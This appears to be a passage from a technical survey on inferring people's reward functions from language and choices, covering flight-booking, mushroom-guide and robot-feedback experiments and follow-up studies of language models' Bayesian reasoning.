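P(w | u, list) ∝ S(u | w, list) · P(w)

The model starts by assigning equal probability to all possible sets of reward weights, which is correct here because the game draws them at random. After each message, it updates these probabilities and uses the result as the prior for the next round. To choose a flight from a new list, it averages the sets of weights in proportion to their probability and picks the flight with the highest reward under that average.

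### One request, two explanations

Ana and Ben from the first section show how the mixture behaves. Ana likes JetBlue, and Ben likes expensive flights. Given an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight, both want the JetBlue one. The customer says, "The JetBlue flight." The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Since Ana and Ben want the same flight, each would use these words to point it out with the same probability, say 0.4. But suppose Ana would say "JetBlue" to describe her preferences with probability 0.30, and Ben would say it to describe his with probability 0.02. With α = 0.5, the probability of the message is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35 for Ana and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21 for Ben. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the speaker is Ana is now 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.21) = 0.625.

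| Evidence used | Probability of the message: Ana | Probability of the message: Ben | Belief in Ana | Belief in Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wording only | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Both, α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The mixture gives a much more cautious estimate than the wording alone, because it allows for the possibility that the customer was only identifying a flight. One request can hardly raise the belief in Ana any further. Even if Ben would never describe himself with the word "JetBlue", his probability of making the request would still be 0.20, and the belief in Ana would reach only 0.64. A second request of the same kind, about a similar list, raises the belief from 0.625 to 0.735. By then, a system that used only the wording would give Ana a probability above 0.99, although the customer might simply find airline names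 the quickest way to identify a flight.

### How well it predicted the next choice

Lin and colleagues tested the model on 91 games kept out of the training data. The model processed the messages in order and updated its beliefs after each one. They then generated 1,000 new random lists of three flights and counted how often the model's estimated weights picked the same flight as the true weights. They also tested an action-only version, with α = 1, and a reward-only version, with α = 0. The oracle in the last row uses whichever of those two versions did better in each round, based on the results.

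| Method | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | about 33 |
| Action only | 52.8 |
| Reward only (wording) | 57.8 |
| Action and reward | 59.1 |
| Oracle that picks the better version each round | 62.9 |

For comparison, a system given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2 per cent. The full model does almost as well from a few short messages, none of which states a weight as a number. But it is not yet accurate enough to guess in every round. At 59.1 per cent accuracy, it would lose about 26 points a round on average, more than the 20 points deducted for asking for help. It would do better to guess only when its confidence was high, which it can calculate from the probabilities it keeps.

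Much of this accuracy depends on considering what else the speaker could have said. Lin and colleagues tried two simpler versions that infer the weights directly from a message, without comparing it to alternatives. These versions scored 53.6 and 52.7 per cent.

### Why wording helps early and actions help later

The full model's lead over the action-only version was largest after the first few messages and generally shrank as more arrived, while its lead over the reward-only version generally grew. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that customers tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, so one message can reveal the weights that matter most. One choice of flight reveals much less, because a choice among three flights carries at most log₂3, or about 1.6, of the 18.6 bits needed to identify all eight weights.

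A customer who loves JetBlue will probably mention JetBlue in the first round and again in the fourth, after the assistant has already learned this preference. The assistant can still learn from the repeated message because the list of flights is new each round. Suppose the next list has a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight, and the customer again says, "The JetBlue flight." Ben would have wanted the Delta flight and would not have called it JetBlue, so his action probability falls to 0. The probability of the message is still 0.35 for Ana but only 0.01 for Ben, so the assistant's belief that the customer is Ana rises from 0.625 to 0.98.

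A flight can also provide evidence about features that the customer never mentions. In one of the real games, the message was about price and stops, and the reward-only version updated its beliefs about those two features. The action-only version inferred from the chosen flight that the customer might like to arrive well before a meeting, which was true. The full model made both inferences.

Compared with the action-only version, the reward-only version did best on long descriptions, such as one that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" The action-only version had its largest advantage on "the cheaper the better", even though that message states a preference. The message covers only one of the eight weights, while the flight it refers to provides a little evidence about all of them.

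### How much the combination adds

The gain from adding actions to wording is small, at 1.3 points. Lin and colleagues report that it is statistically significant in a paired test, which compares the models on the same rounds. But when they split the results by the number of messages received, the lead over the reward-only version was significant only after five or more. Fewer than 25 rounds came after exactly five messages and fewer than 25 after six, so this result rests on little data. The 12 per cent improvement cited in the paper's introduction is relative to the action-only version and equals 6.3 points. The experiment most firmly establishes that a system discards useful information if it uses a request only to identify a flight.

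Some of the shortfall comes from misreading the request. The base listener picked the customer's best flight in only 74 per cent of rounds, and each mistake adds false evidence to the action term. When Lin and colleagues skipped the update whenever the base listener was wrong, the full model's lead over the reward-only version after six messages rose by 4 points to 6. A real booking site could get much the same benefit by having customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

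Another weakness is that α is fixed. The model gives "jetblue one" and a long list of likes and dislikes the same prior chance of describing preferences rather than pointing to a flight, even though length alone is a strong clue. The oracle's 62.9 per cent gives some idea of what a better choice could achieve, but no real system could match it reliably because the oracle has access to the true weights. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing between the versions according to the message or existing information about the user. They admit that this is difficult for a request like "i like the cheap jetblue flight", where the airline may be a preference or just a label.

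The 57.8 per cent for wording alone may be higher than ordinary requests would allow, because the game probably led players to reveal more in their wording. Players could read their preferences off the screen, whereas real travellers have no such list and may find it harder to say what matters. Players also knew that the assistant would have to choose for them later, and they earned more if it chose well, so they had more reason to explain themselves than somebody using a booking site for the first time.

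Assigned preferences also make the task harder because the weights are random. As many players want high fares as low ones, so the model cannot rely on the usual preference for low fares. A real assistant could, so its first guesses would be much better. Lin and colleagues leave this to future work, along with the study of how people communicate their real preferences.

The 91 test games were the highest-scoring of the 813, in which the two players had understood each other best. Choosing them is a reasonable way to obtain clear language, but the model would probably do worse with an average customer. The selection is less likely to explain the ranking of the three versions, since they all received the same messages, although clear speakers may help the reward-only version more than the action-only one. There is also no comparable human score, because the human assistants chose from only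 one new list at a time, while the models were tested on 1,000.

### Later uses of the task

Peng and colleagues kept the customers' wording but used it for a simpler purpose. They sampled 20 of the reward functions with their descriptions and had the language model GPT-4 mark each of the eight features as relevant or irrelevant. They used these marks to create extra training data for a reward model. If a customer prefers one flight to another and mentions only the price, swapping the two flights' numbers of stops should not change the preference, so the swapped pair can serve as another example. If four features are unmentioned, swapping them in every combination yields 15 more comparisons from the original one.

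The pragmatic learner in the shape game took a teacher's silence about a feature to mean that the feature was bad. Peng and colleagues take silence to mean that the feature doesn't matter, and only for the two flights being compared. This seems the safer inference for flights, where a customer may leave out the number of stops simply because both flights have one stop. Their method reached an accurate reward with fewer comparisons than ordinary training on pairwise preferences. But it also used comparisons of individual features, so the descriptions may account for only part of the gain.

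More recent work on the task relies on users' choices instead of their wording, so it bears only on the action half of Lin and colleagues' model. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. After each round, the model learned which of the three flights the user wanted, but not why. The flights had only four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price). Airline was not one of them, so a user could not have asked for "the JetBlue flight".

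With four features and five possible weights for each, there are 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. This is few enough for an exact calculation. Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. It then recommends a flight using the average weights of the remaining users. After five rounds, it picks the right flight from new lists 81 per cent of the time, which is about the best any system could do with this evidence.

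Most of the language models Qiu and colleagues tested barely learned from the choices. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 37 per cent after both one round and five. Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45 to 58 per cent. Human volunteers playing the assistant reached 47 per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers leave open how well newer models trained to reason at length would do.

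They then trained three of the smaller models further on 6,240 sample conversations, in two ways. In one set of conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds.

| Model | No further training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
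|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

A teacher that makes mistakes does better than one that is always right because, in the first round, the right answer depends on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to observe. A model trained on such answers has to imitate choices that the conversation doesn't explain. The Bayesian guess depends only on what the user has chosen so far, so the model can learn the rule that connects the two. Mistakes alone don't help, since Gemma reached only 45 per cent when Qiu and colleagues added random errors to the right answers.

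Bayesian training on flights alone also raised Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels, from 37 to 66 per cent, and real products from a shopping site, from 54 to 73 per cent. A program like the Bayesian Assistant would be very hard to write for the shopping task, because there is no practical way to list every possible user.

One of their smaller experiments does involve preferences in words. They gave the untrained Gemma a verbal summary of what the Bayesian Assistant had inferred about the user, so that it only had to apply the summary to a list of flights. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 38 per cent. When they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and had a separate program choose the flight from those ratings, the summary raised accuracy from 48 to 62 per cent. Gemma was much better at restating the user's preferences than at using them to choose a flight. It makes sense to keep an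 explicit reward function outside a language model like this, as Lin and colleagues do.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose flights. Models without special training did well on these choices from the start, though they did not improve from round to round. Most people like cheap flights, and van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) point out in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that these models often assume everyone does. This supports the suspicion that FlightPref's random weights make the problem harder than it is in practice.

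The same people's choices did not always match the preferences they had just stated, and every system did worse with them than with simulated users. In FlightPref, Lin and colleagues' game, the words and the right flight come from one set of weights, so over time they should lead to the same answer. A real customer's words and choices may conflict, and a mixture with a fixed α cannot determine which is more reliable.

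Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They measured how often each version of Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation in the fifth round. The Bayes-trained version agreed 84 per cent of the time, the answer-trained version 69 per cent, and the untrained version at a rate close to chance. Even a model that always agreed with the Bayesian Assistant would pick the user's true choice only 81 per cent of the time, because that is how often the Assistant picked it.

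Agreement alone does not show that a model has estimated the user's weights, so Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read beliefs about the weights from the model's internal activity. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both trained versions, more clearly in the Bayes-trained one. The researchers then fed these beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayes-trained version, this raised agreement only from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the answer-trained version, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent, so this model held information about the user that it did not use in its recommendations.

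Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the beliefs directly by blending in activity recorded from cases where the user had a strong preference, for example for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayes-trained version responded correctly 77 per cent of the time and the answer-trained version 52 per cent, which is about chance. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayes-trained version, because they had chosen which layers and words to alter by what worked for it.

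## Instructions versus descriptions: Sumers et al. (2022)

In the flight game, a fixed weight α set how much customers were thinking about the flight in front of them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers et al., 2022) ties the same trade-off to the horizon, the number of decisions the listener will make before the two talk again. A speaker can know this number. Someone who watches a robot's every move can just name the next action, while someone about to leave it alone for a month has to explain what is good and what is bad. The paper works out when each kind of message is better and what a listener can infer from the speaker's choice between them.

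### The mushroom game

A guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its colour and texture.

| | Green (+2) | Red (0) | Blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted (+1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Solid (0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped (−1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |

A patch has three different mushrooms out of nine, so there are 84 possible patches, and the tourist picks one mushroom from each patch they visit. The guide knows all the values but sees only the first patch, and can send one message before the tourist starts picking.

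An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms. A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. Each mushroom appears in a third of the patches, so an instruction doesn't help the listener choose in the other two thirds.

A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". With six features and five values from −2 to 2, there are 30 descriptions, most of them false. The literal listener rules out every set of weights that contradicts the description and treats the rest as equally likely. Each of the other five weights then averages 0, so after "blue is −2" the listener expects −2 from any blue mushroom and 0 from any other. It chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 3.

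### What a message is worth

Speakers in most Rational Speech Acts models try to inform the listener. Here, the speaker tries to get the listener as much reward as possible, both in the patch they can see and in later ones:

U_present(u | s, w) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

U_future(u | w) = Σ P(s) · U_present(u | s, w)

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

The first sum runs over the mushrooms a in patch s, and π is the probability that a literal listener picks mushroom a after hearing the message u. The second sum runs over all 84 patches. When the horizon H is 1, only the visible patch matters, and when H is 4, it makes up a quarter of the total.

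Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). The table applies the formulas to one instruction and two true descriptions.

| Message | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

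The instruction gets the tourist the best mushroom in this patch but leaves them picking at random in two thirds of later patches. "Blue is −2" does almost as well here, because only one mushroom isn't blue, and it also helps in later patches with blue mushrooms. "Green is +2" is useless in a patch with no green mushrooms, but over a long trip it is the most valuable thing a guide can say. In the paper's own example, the simulated speaker shifts in the same order, from the spotted red mushroom to the blue feature and then to the green one.

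At H = 1, instructions earn an average of 1.75 across all first patches, the highest possible score, because a guide can always name the best mushroom present. But even the best general instruction, "take the spotted green mushroom", earns only 0.75 per patch in the long run. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, speakers who could use both instructions and descriptions used only descriptions once the horizon was longer than 2.

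The small patches make descriptions look more useful at short horizons than they would be with more options. With only three mushrooms, describing one feature is often enough to single out the best. Sumers and colleagues found that simulated speakers relied more on instructions as the number of mushrooms in the patch increased. A supervised robot in a kitchen has far more than three possible actions, so an instruction naming the right one should have a larger advantage there.

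### Mistaking an instruction for a lesson

To learn from such a speaker, the listener works backwards from the message to the weights. Sumers and colleagues compare this to inverse reward design, a 2017 method in which the agent treats a programmer's reward function as evidence about what the programmer wanted in the environment they had in mind, and stays unsure about everything else. A sentence can serve as the same kind of evidence, and it can come from someone who could never write a reward function. But a programmer usually designs for a known environment, whereas a speaker may be thinking of this patch alone or of many patches that nobody has seen yet, and the listener has to know which.

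Suppose all three mushrooms in a patch are bad: a striped red one (−1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). The guide says, "Take the striped red one." A literal listener will keep picking striped red mushrooms even when a spotted green one is available, and will average −0.25 in later patches, which is worse than picking at random. A pragmatic listener that assumes H = 1 infers only that striped red is better than the two alternatives, which suggests, correctly, that blue is bad. A pragmatic listener that assumes a long horizon infers that red and stripes are probably both good, because nobody would recommend striped red mushrooms for a whole trip otherwise, but stripes are actually worth −1.

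Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this kind of mistake with demonstrations. A robot that knows walking on the pavement is acceptable watches a person cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a "literal" person, who just wants to get across, uses grass and pavement equally often, while a "pedagogic" person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is acceptable.

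The person takes the pavement. If the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely and assumes the person is literal, it now assigns a probability of one third to the grass being acceptable. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, that probability falls to zero. Wrongly assuming a pedagogic person may therefore make the robot certain of something false, whereas wrongly assuming a literal one leaves it favouring the right answer with less confidence than it could have.

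Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where person and robot share the same payoff U:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it, and the third because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a pedagogic robot with a literal person does no better than any other pairing, and usually does worse.

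They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which carried a penalty. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic model fitted only 70 per cent of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations, a mixture of this kind lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent. That would still have left it ahead, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. A more accurate model of people would not necessarily help. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at recovering the goals behind it.

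The overgeneralizing listener in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* made the same mistake with language. It assumed horizons of up to 10, while the simulated speaker optimized only for the visible patch.

### Inferring the horizon and the reward together

The remedy in both papers is to treat the horizon as another unknown:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here S₁ is the probability that a speaker with weights w and horizon H would send the message u. The sum runs over the possible horizons, which were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 in the simulations, all equally likely beforehand. The listener works out what the message implies at each horizon and averages the conclusions, giving more weight to horizons that make the message likely.

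The form of the message is strong evidence of the guide's horizon. Suppose guides thinking only of this patch give instructions 70 per cent of the time, and guides thinking of four patches do so 20 per cent of the time. If the two horizons were equally likely beforehand, an instruction raises the probability of the short horizon to 78 per cent, and a description lowers it to 27 per cent. The listener therefore generalizes more cautiously from "take the striped red one" than from "blue is −2".

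This clue may be why the approach works better here than it did for Milli and Dragan, whose robot did no better than before when they gave it a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It is fairly clear that a statement about what blue is worth in general is meant as a lesson, but there is no way to tell this from a path across a grid alone.

### The experiment

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people on Prolific to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists without ever seeing how they did, for a total of 2,772 messages. The guide saw the tourist's first patch and how many more the tourist would visit (none, one or three, for horizons of 1, 2 and 4). Guides chose their messages from drop-down menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The researchers had removed red, solid and the value 0 from the descriptions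 so that finding a description would not take much more effort than finding an instruction.

Guides mostly gave instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at longer horizons, as the theory predicts, and nearly all of them used both. The researchers then gave each message to several listeners and measured their future reward and regret. Future reward is the average a listener would earn across all 84 patches, where picking at random earns 0 and a listener with perfect knowledge earns 1.75. Regret is the reward a listener loses by not always taking the best mushroom. To measure regret, the researchers had each listener start with what it had learned from the message, then make 25 choices and learn from noisy rewards as it went. Like the learners in the shape game, the listener acts on weights drawn at random from its beliefs.

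| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single message cut regret by 16 per cent when the listener took it literally, and by 22 per cent with the best pragmatic listener. These percentages depend on how hard it is to learn without help, which Sumers and colleagues say they set arbitrarily. With noisier rewards, a message would reduce regret more.

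The listener that inferred the horizon slightly outperformed the one that was told it. It may have done so because guides don't always plan for the full horizon. A guide advising a tourist with four patches ahead may still just point out the best mushroom in view, and a listener that infers the horizon can allow for that. But the difference is only 0.01, and the researchers chose the speaker's β using the same messages. The order reverses at β = 1. The listener that was told the horizon also did better on regret. The more dependable finding is that both clearly beat the literal listener at every β from 1 to 10.

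The two listeners with fixed horizons test Milli and Dragan's warning. Their literal robot assumes that a person is simply acting well in the situation at hand, so its nearest equivalent here is the listener that assumes H = 1. That was supposed to be the safer assumption, but it scored 0.83, against 0.91 for H = 4. This does not contradict their proof, which compares two mismatched pairs and does not determine which robot is best for a population that includes both kinds of people. In this experiment, about two thirds of the messages were for tourists with more patches ahead, so assuming a longer horizon was usually closer to the truth. The H = 1 listener could well do better among users who mostly give orders for the moment.

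### Why guides did not exaggerate

Sumers and colleagues report that the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more future reward than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, higher than any listener in the table.

The loss on descriptions comes from a wrong prediction about people. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward has reason to exaggerate. In the patch with one spotted red and two blue mushrooms, the true message "spotted is +1" leads a literal listener to the red one 91 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.68. The false message "spotted is +2" makes the listener choose the red one more often and raises the average to 0.98. Even across all 84 patches, the exaggeration earns 0.64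 and the truth 0.56. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which a speaker that maximized reward in the visible context told the truth only 36 per cent of the time, although it became more truthful when it had to consider more possible choices.

The guides almost always told the truth, but the pragmatic listener assumed some exaggeration. Given "spotted is +1", it therefore kept a substantial probability on +2, which lowered its accuracy without any benefit.

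One practical reason for honesty is that a false weight can lead to bad choices when combined with a true one. A tourist who believes that spots are worth +2 and later learns that green is worth +2 will think a spotted red mushroom is as good as a solid green one, though it is worth half as much. Guides in the experiment sent each tourist only one message, so this problem could not arise, but they may have been following a habit that helps in ordinary conversation. The attention checks may also have encouraged honesty, because the researchers discarded the data of any guide who failed to give a feature's true value on at least seven of eight check trials.

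Later experiments support the view that people care about truth for its own sake. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, found that when truth and usefulness conflict, people trade one against the other by degrees. Their speaker maximizes

λ · U_relevance + (1 − λ) · U_truth

less any cost of producing the message. U_relevance is the listener's expected reward, and U_truth is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. According to Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a version of the model in computer code, the best-fitting λ was 0.55 when people chose freely from all 30 descriptions without any push towards truth or relevance. In the patch above, exaggerating about spots gains 0.30 in relevance and loses 2 in truth, so it would pay only if λ were above about 0.87. A listener with this speaker model could trust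 most descriptions while still allowing for the occasional useful falsehood.

### What the game leaves out

The guides chose their messages from menus, so the researchers never had to decide whether a message was an instruction or a description. The two are harder to tell apart when people speak freely. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" names an action but may also describe a preference, and a listener that misclassified it would also get the horizon wrong. The listener also knew exactly what every word referred to, and the messages gave it values as numbers, whereas people more often say that they "quite like" something.

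The training may also have exaggerated the shift towards descriptions. Guides learned in training that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would pick at random. Few people expect that of a human listener, who would probably look for a similar mushroom. Guides who expected the tourist to generalize like this might give more instructions.

The guides' values differed only in which colours and textures were good. The experiment therefore shows that the listener recovers one reward function well, in a world where one feature matters most and a single sentence can convey it. With dozens of similarly important features, one description would help much less. Collecting several descriptions may be practical, since Peng and colleagues, who also used a mushroom task, found that asking people which features had mattered in each comparison did not significantly increase their effort.

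Each choice was also a single step. In a longer task, an instruction can refer to anything from one movement to a whole errand, and the listener would have to plan as well as learn the reward. Sumers and colleagues leave longer tasks to later work, as well as conversations in which the listener can reply.

### The same mistake in language models

A listener can find out what a speaker meant by asking, but has to know when to ask. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in three language models from 2025. The models built structures from coloured blocks for two simulated speakers, who sometimes left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the previous structure when the speaker was Pia, but in only four of 12 cases when it was Lisa. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. The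 best strategy was therefore to guess with Pia and ask Lisa. Assuming a match with Lisa loses 3.3 points on average, while asking her and then building correctly earns a net 5.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4 |

None of the models adjusted much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction. In a separate test, where the models rated their confidence and could not ask, GPT-5.1 rated its confidence 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia on a four-point scale. It distinguished between the speakers but did not use the difference when deciding whether to ask. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to compute the speaker's reliability or horizon explicitly,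 as Sumers and colleagues do, instead of assuming that a capable model will act on it.

Assistants that store notes about their users can also misjudge horizons. *MemBubble* (2026) checks such notes for one-off requests recorded as lasting preferences. In its example, a user asks once for code in ANSI C, an older standard version of C, and the assistant notes that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C. The assistant makes the same mistake as a listener who assumes H = 4 when the speaker meant H = 1, but its note may influence hundreds of later answers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that benchmarks for stored preferences reward agents for following them more closely, and that none rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference that no longer holds.

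## Comparative remarks to a robot: Yang et al. (2024) and Hirota et al. (2025)

The guides in the mushroom game could state a feature's value as a number ("blue is −2"). Someone watching a robot in a kitchen is more likely to say "move farther from the stove", which compares the robot's motion with a better one. A remark like this gives a direction of improvement but no absolute value. A person might say it whether they want ten more centimetres of clearance or want the robot on the other side of the room.

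Yang and colleagues learn a reward from what they call comparative language feedback. The robot shows one trajectory, the user types one remark about it, and the cycle repeats. With pairwise preferences, the user must watch two trajectories to give an answer that carries at most one bit of information, and cannot say what was wrong with the worse one.

### A shared space for motions and sentences

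The method turns trajectories and sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length, and arranges them so that a remark's embedding matches the step from one trajectory to another. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, one for distance from the stove and one for speed. If trajectory A is at (0.2, 0.5) and trajectory B is at (0.6, 0.5), the step from A to B is (0.4, 0), and the embedding of "move farther from the stove" should point the same way. In practice, a neural network learns the space, and its axes have no names.

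Each training example is a pair of trajectories with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. The sentence does not have to express anyone's preference. For example, "Move faster" fits any pair in which the second trajectory is faster, even if every user would like the robot to slow down. The robot can therefore learn what the words mean once, before it interacts with any particular user.

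One network encodes the trajectories from camera images and readings of the robot's own position. T5, a pretrained language model from Google, encodes the sentences. Training minimizes this loss:

L_align = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here φ_A and φ_B are the embeddings of the two trajectories, and ψ is the embedding of the sentence. The loss is small when ψ points in the same direction as the step. In the example, if "move farther from the stove" has the embedding (1, 0), the dot product is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. For "move closer to the stove", with the embedding (−1, 0), the loss would be 0.91.

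A second term in the loss keeps trajectory embeddings no longer than 1 and sentence embeddings close to length 1. Otherwise the networks could reduce the loss just by making the embeddings longer. As a side effect, "a little farther" and "much farther" become steps of about the same length, so the robot learns little about how large a change the user wants.

Yang and colleagues first trained the trajectory encoder alone and then adjusted T5 along with it. The second stage raised the share of test examples in which the sentence pointed the right way from 76 to 85 per cent in one simulated environment and from 73 to 83 per cent in another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

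### Improving one motion

The simplest use of the space is to replace the current trajectory τ with a better one. The robot searches a stored set of trajectories for the τ′ with the highest value of

ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ · ‖φ‖)

Yang and colleagues describe this as cosine similarity, but their formula doesn't divide by the length of the step φ′ − φ, as a true cosine would. A long step in the right direction can therefore score higher than a short one, so a robot that only needed to move slightly farther from the stove may overshoot.

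In simulation, 15 rounds of remarks consistently improved the trajectory but did not produce the best one available. Because each round uses only the latest remark, a robot that has moved away from the stove may move back towards it when the user asks for more speed, and it can cycle between several good trajectories. To avoid this, the robot has to combine the remarks into a reward function.

### From many remarks to a reward

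The reward r is another neural network, which takes an embedding and returns a number. For each remark, the method constructs an imaginary improved trajectory by adding the sentence to the trajectory that the user saw: φ̂ = φ + ψ. It then treats the remark as a pairwise preference for the imaginary trajectory, using the Boltzmann rule with two options:

P(φ̂ preferred to φ) = exp(r(φ̂)) / (exp(r(φ̂)) + exp(r(φ)))

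The explicit loss is the average of −log P over all the remarks so far. The implicit loss uses the user's choice of topic. The method samples other sentences the user could have typed, adds each one to φ in the same way, and treats the user as preferring φ̂ to all of these alternatives too. Training adjusts the reward network to reduce the sum of the two losses, which worked better in simulation than either loss alone.

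The two losses are easier to compare with a linear reward, r = w · φ. The explicit probability becomes σ(w · ψ), and the implicit one becomes σ(w · (ψ − ψ̃)), where ψ̃ is an alternative sentence. Suppose the only possible remarks are "farther", "closer", "faster" and "slower", and the user says "farther". The explicit loss raises the weight on distance. The implicit loss pushes that weight above the absolute value of the weight on speed. If earlier remarks had given speed a large weight, positive or negative, the implicit loss would shrink it toward zero. Not mentioning a feature therefore makes it less important under the implicit loss, whereas in the shape game it makes the feature bad.

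Neither linear formula contains the trajectory φ, which causes two problems. If the robot's speed is already perfect, a user who cares most about speed will still talk about the stove, and a linear reward would then give the stove more weight. Similarly, "farther" at ten centimetres and "closer" at two metres would cancel out, although together they suggest a preferred distance in between. A neural network can represent such a preference because its output need not keep rising in one direction. But it is trained partly on imaginary trajectories that match no real motion. Trajectory embeddings have a length of at most about 1 and a remark adds a step of about 1, so the imaginary trajectories often lie outside the region of real ones.

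### Choosing which motion to show

The robot in this version picks trajectories to show at random. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) have it pick the trajectory for which the user's remark should be most informative. They use the formula for information gain from the first section, with a remark in place of a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the robot is unsure whether its user cares more about distance or speed. If it shows a trajectory that is too close to the stove but has a good speed, the user will say "farther" in either case, so the robot doesn't learn which matters more. If the trajectory is also too slow, a user who cares more about distance will say "farther" and one who cares more about speed will say "faster", so the robot can tell which it is. Using the formula, the robot also avoids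 trajectories that would leave the user unsure what to say.

The calculation needs a model of what a person with weights w would say about a given trajectory. Hirota and colleagues assume that a remark is more likely the better it matches φ* − φ, the difference between that person's favourite trajectory and the one shown. The trajectory shown matters here, unlike in the linear losses above.

Finding the favourite trajectory for every possible w would be slow, so they use w itself in place of φ*. This works if the reward is linear and both w and the trajectory embeddings have length 1, because w · φ is then largest when φ equals w. It also assumes that every w matches the embedding of some trajectory, but a robot arm may have no motion that is both as fast and as careful as a user would like. They use the linear model only to choose the questions, and train a neural network on the answers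 to learn the final reward.

### Results in simulation

The simulated tasks were lifting a cube near a bottle and pressing a button. Simulated users had random weights on features such as the arm's height, its speed and its distance from an object. They tended to comment on a feature that they weighted heavily and on which the robot fell far short. In both tasks, learning from remarks produced an accurate reward after fewer queries than learning from pairwise preferences, and active choice made learning faster still.

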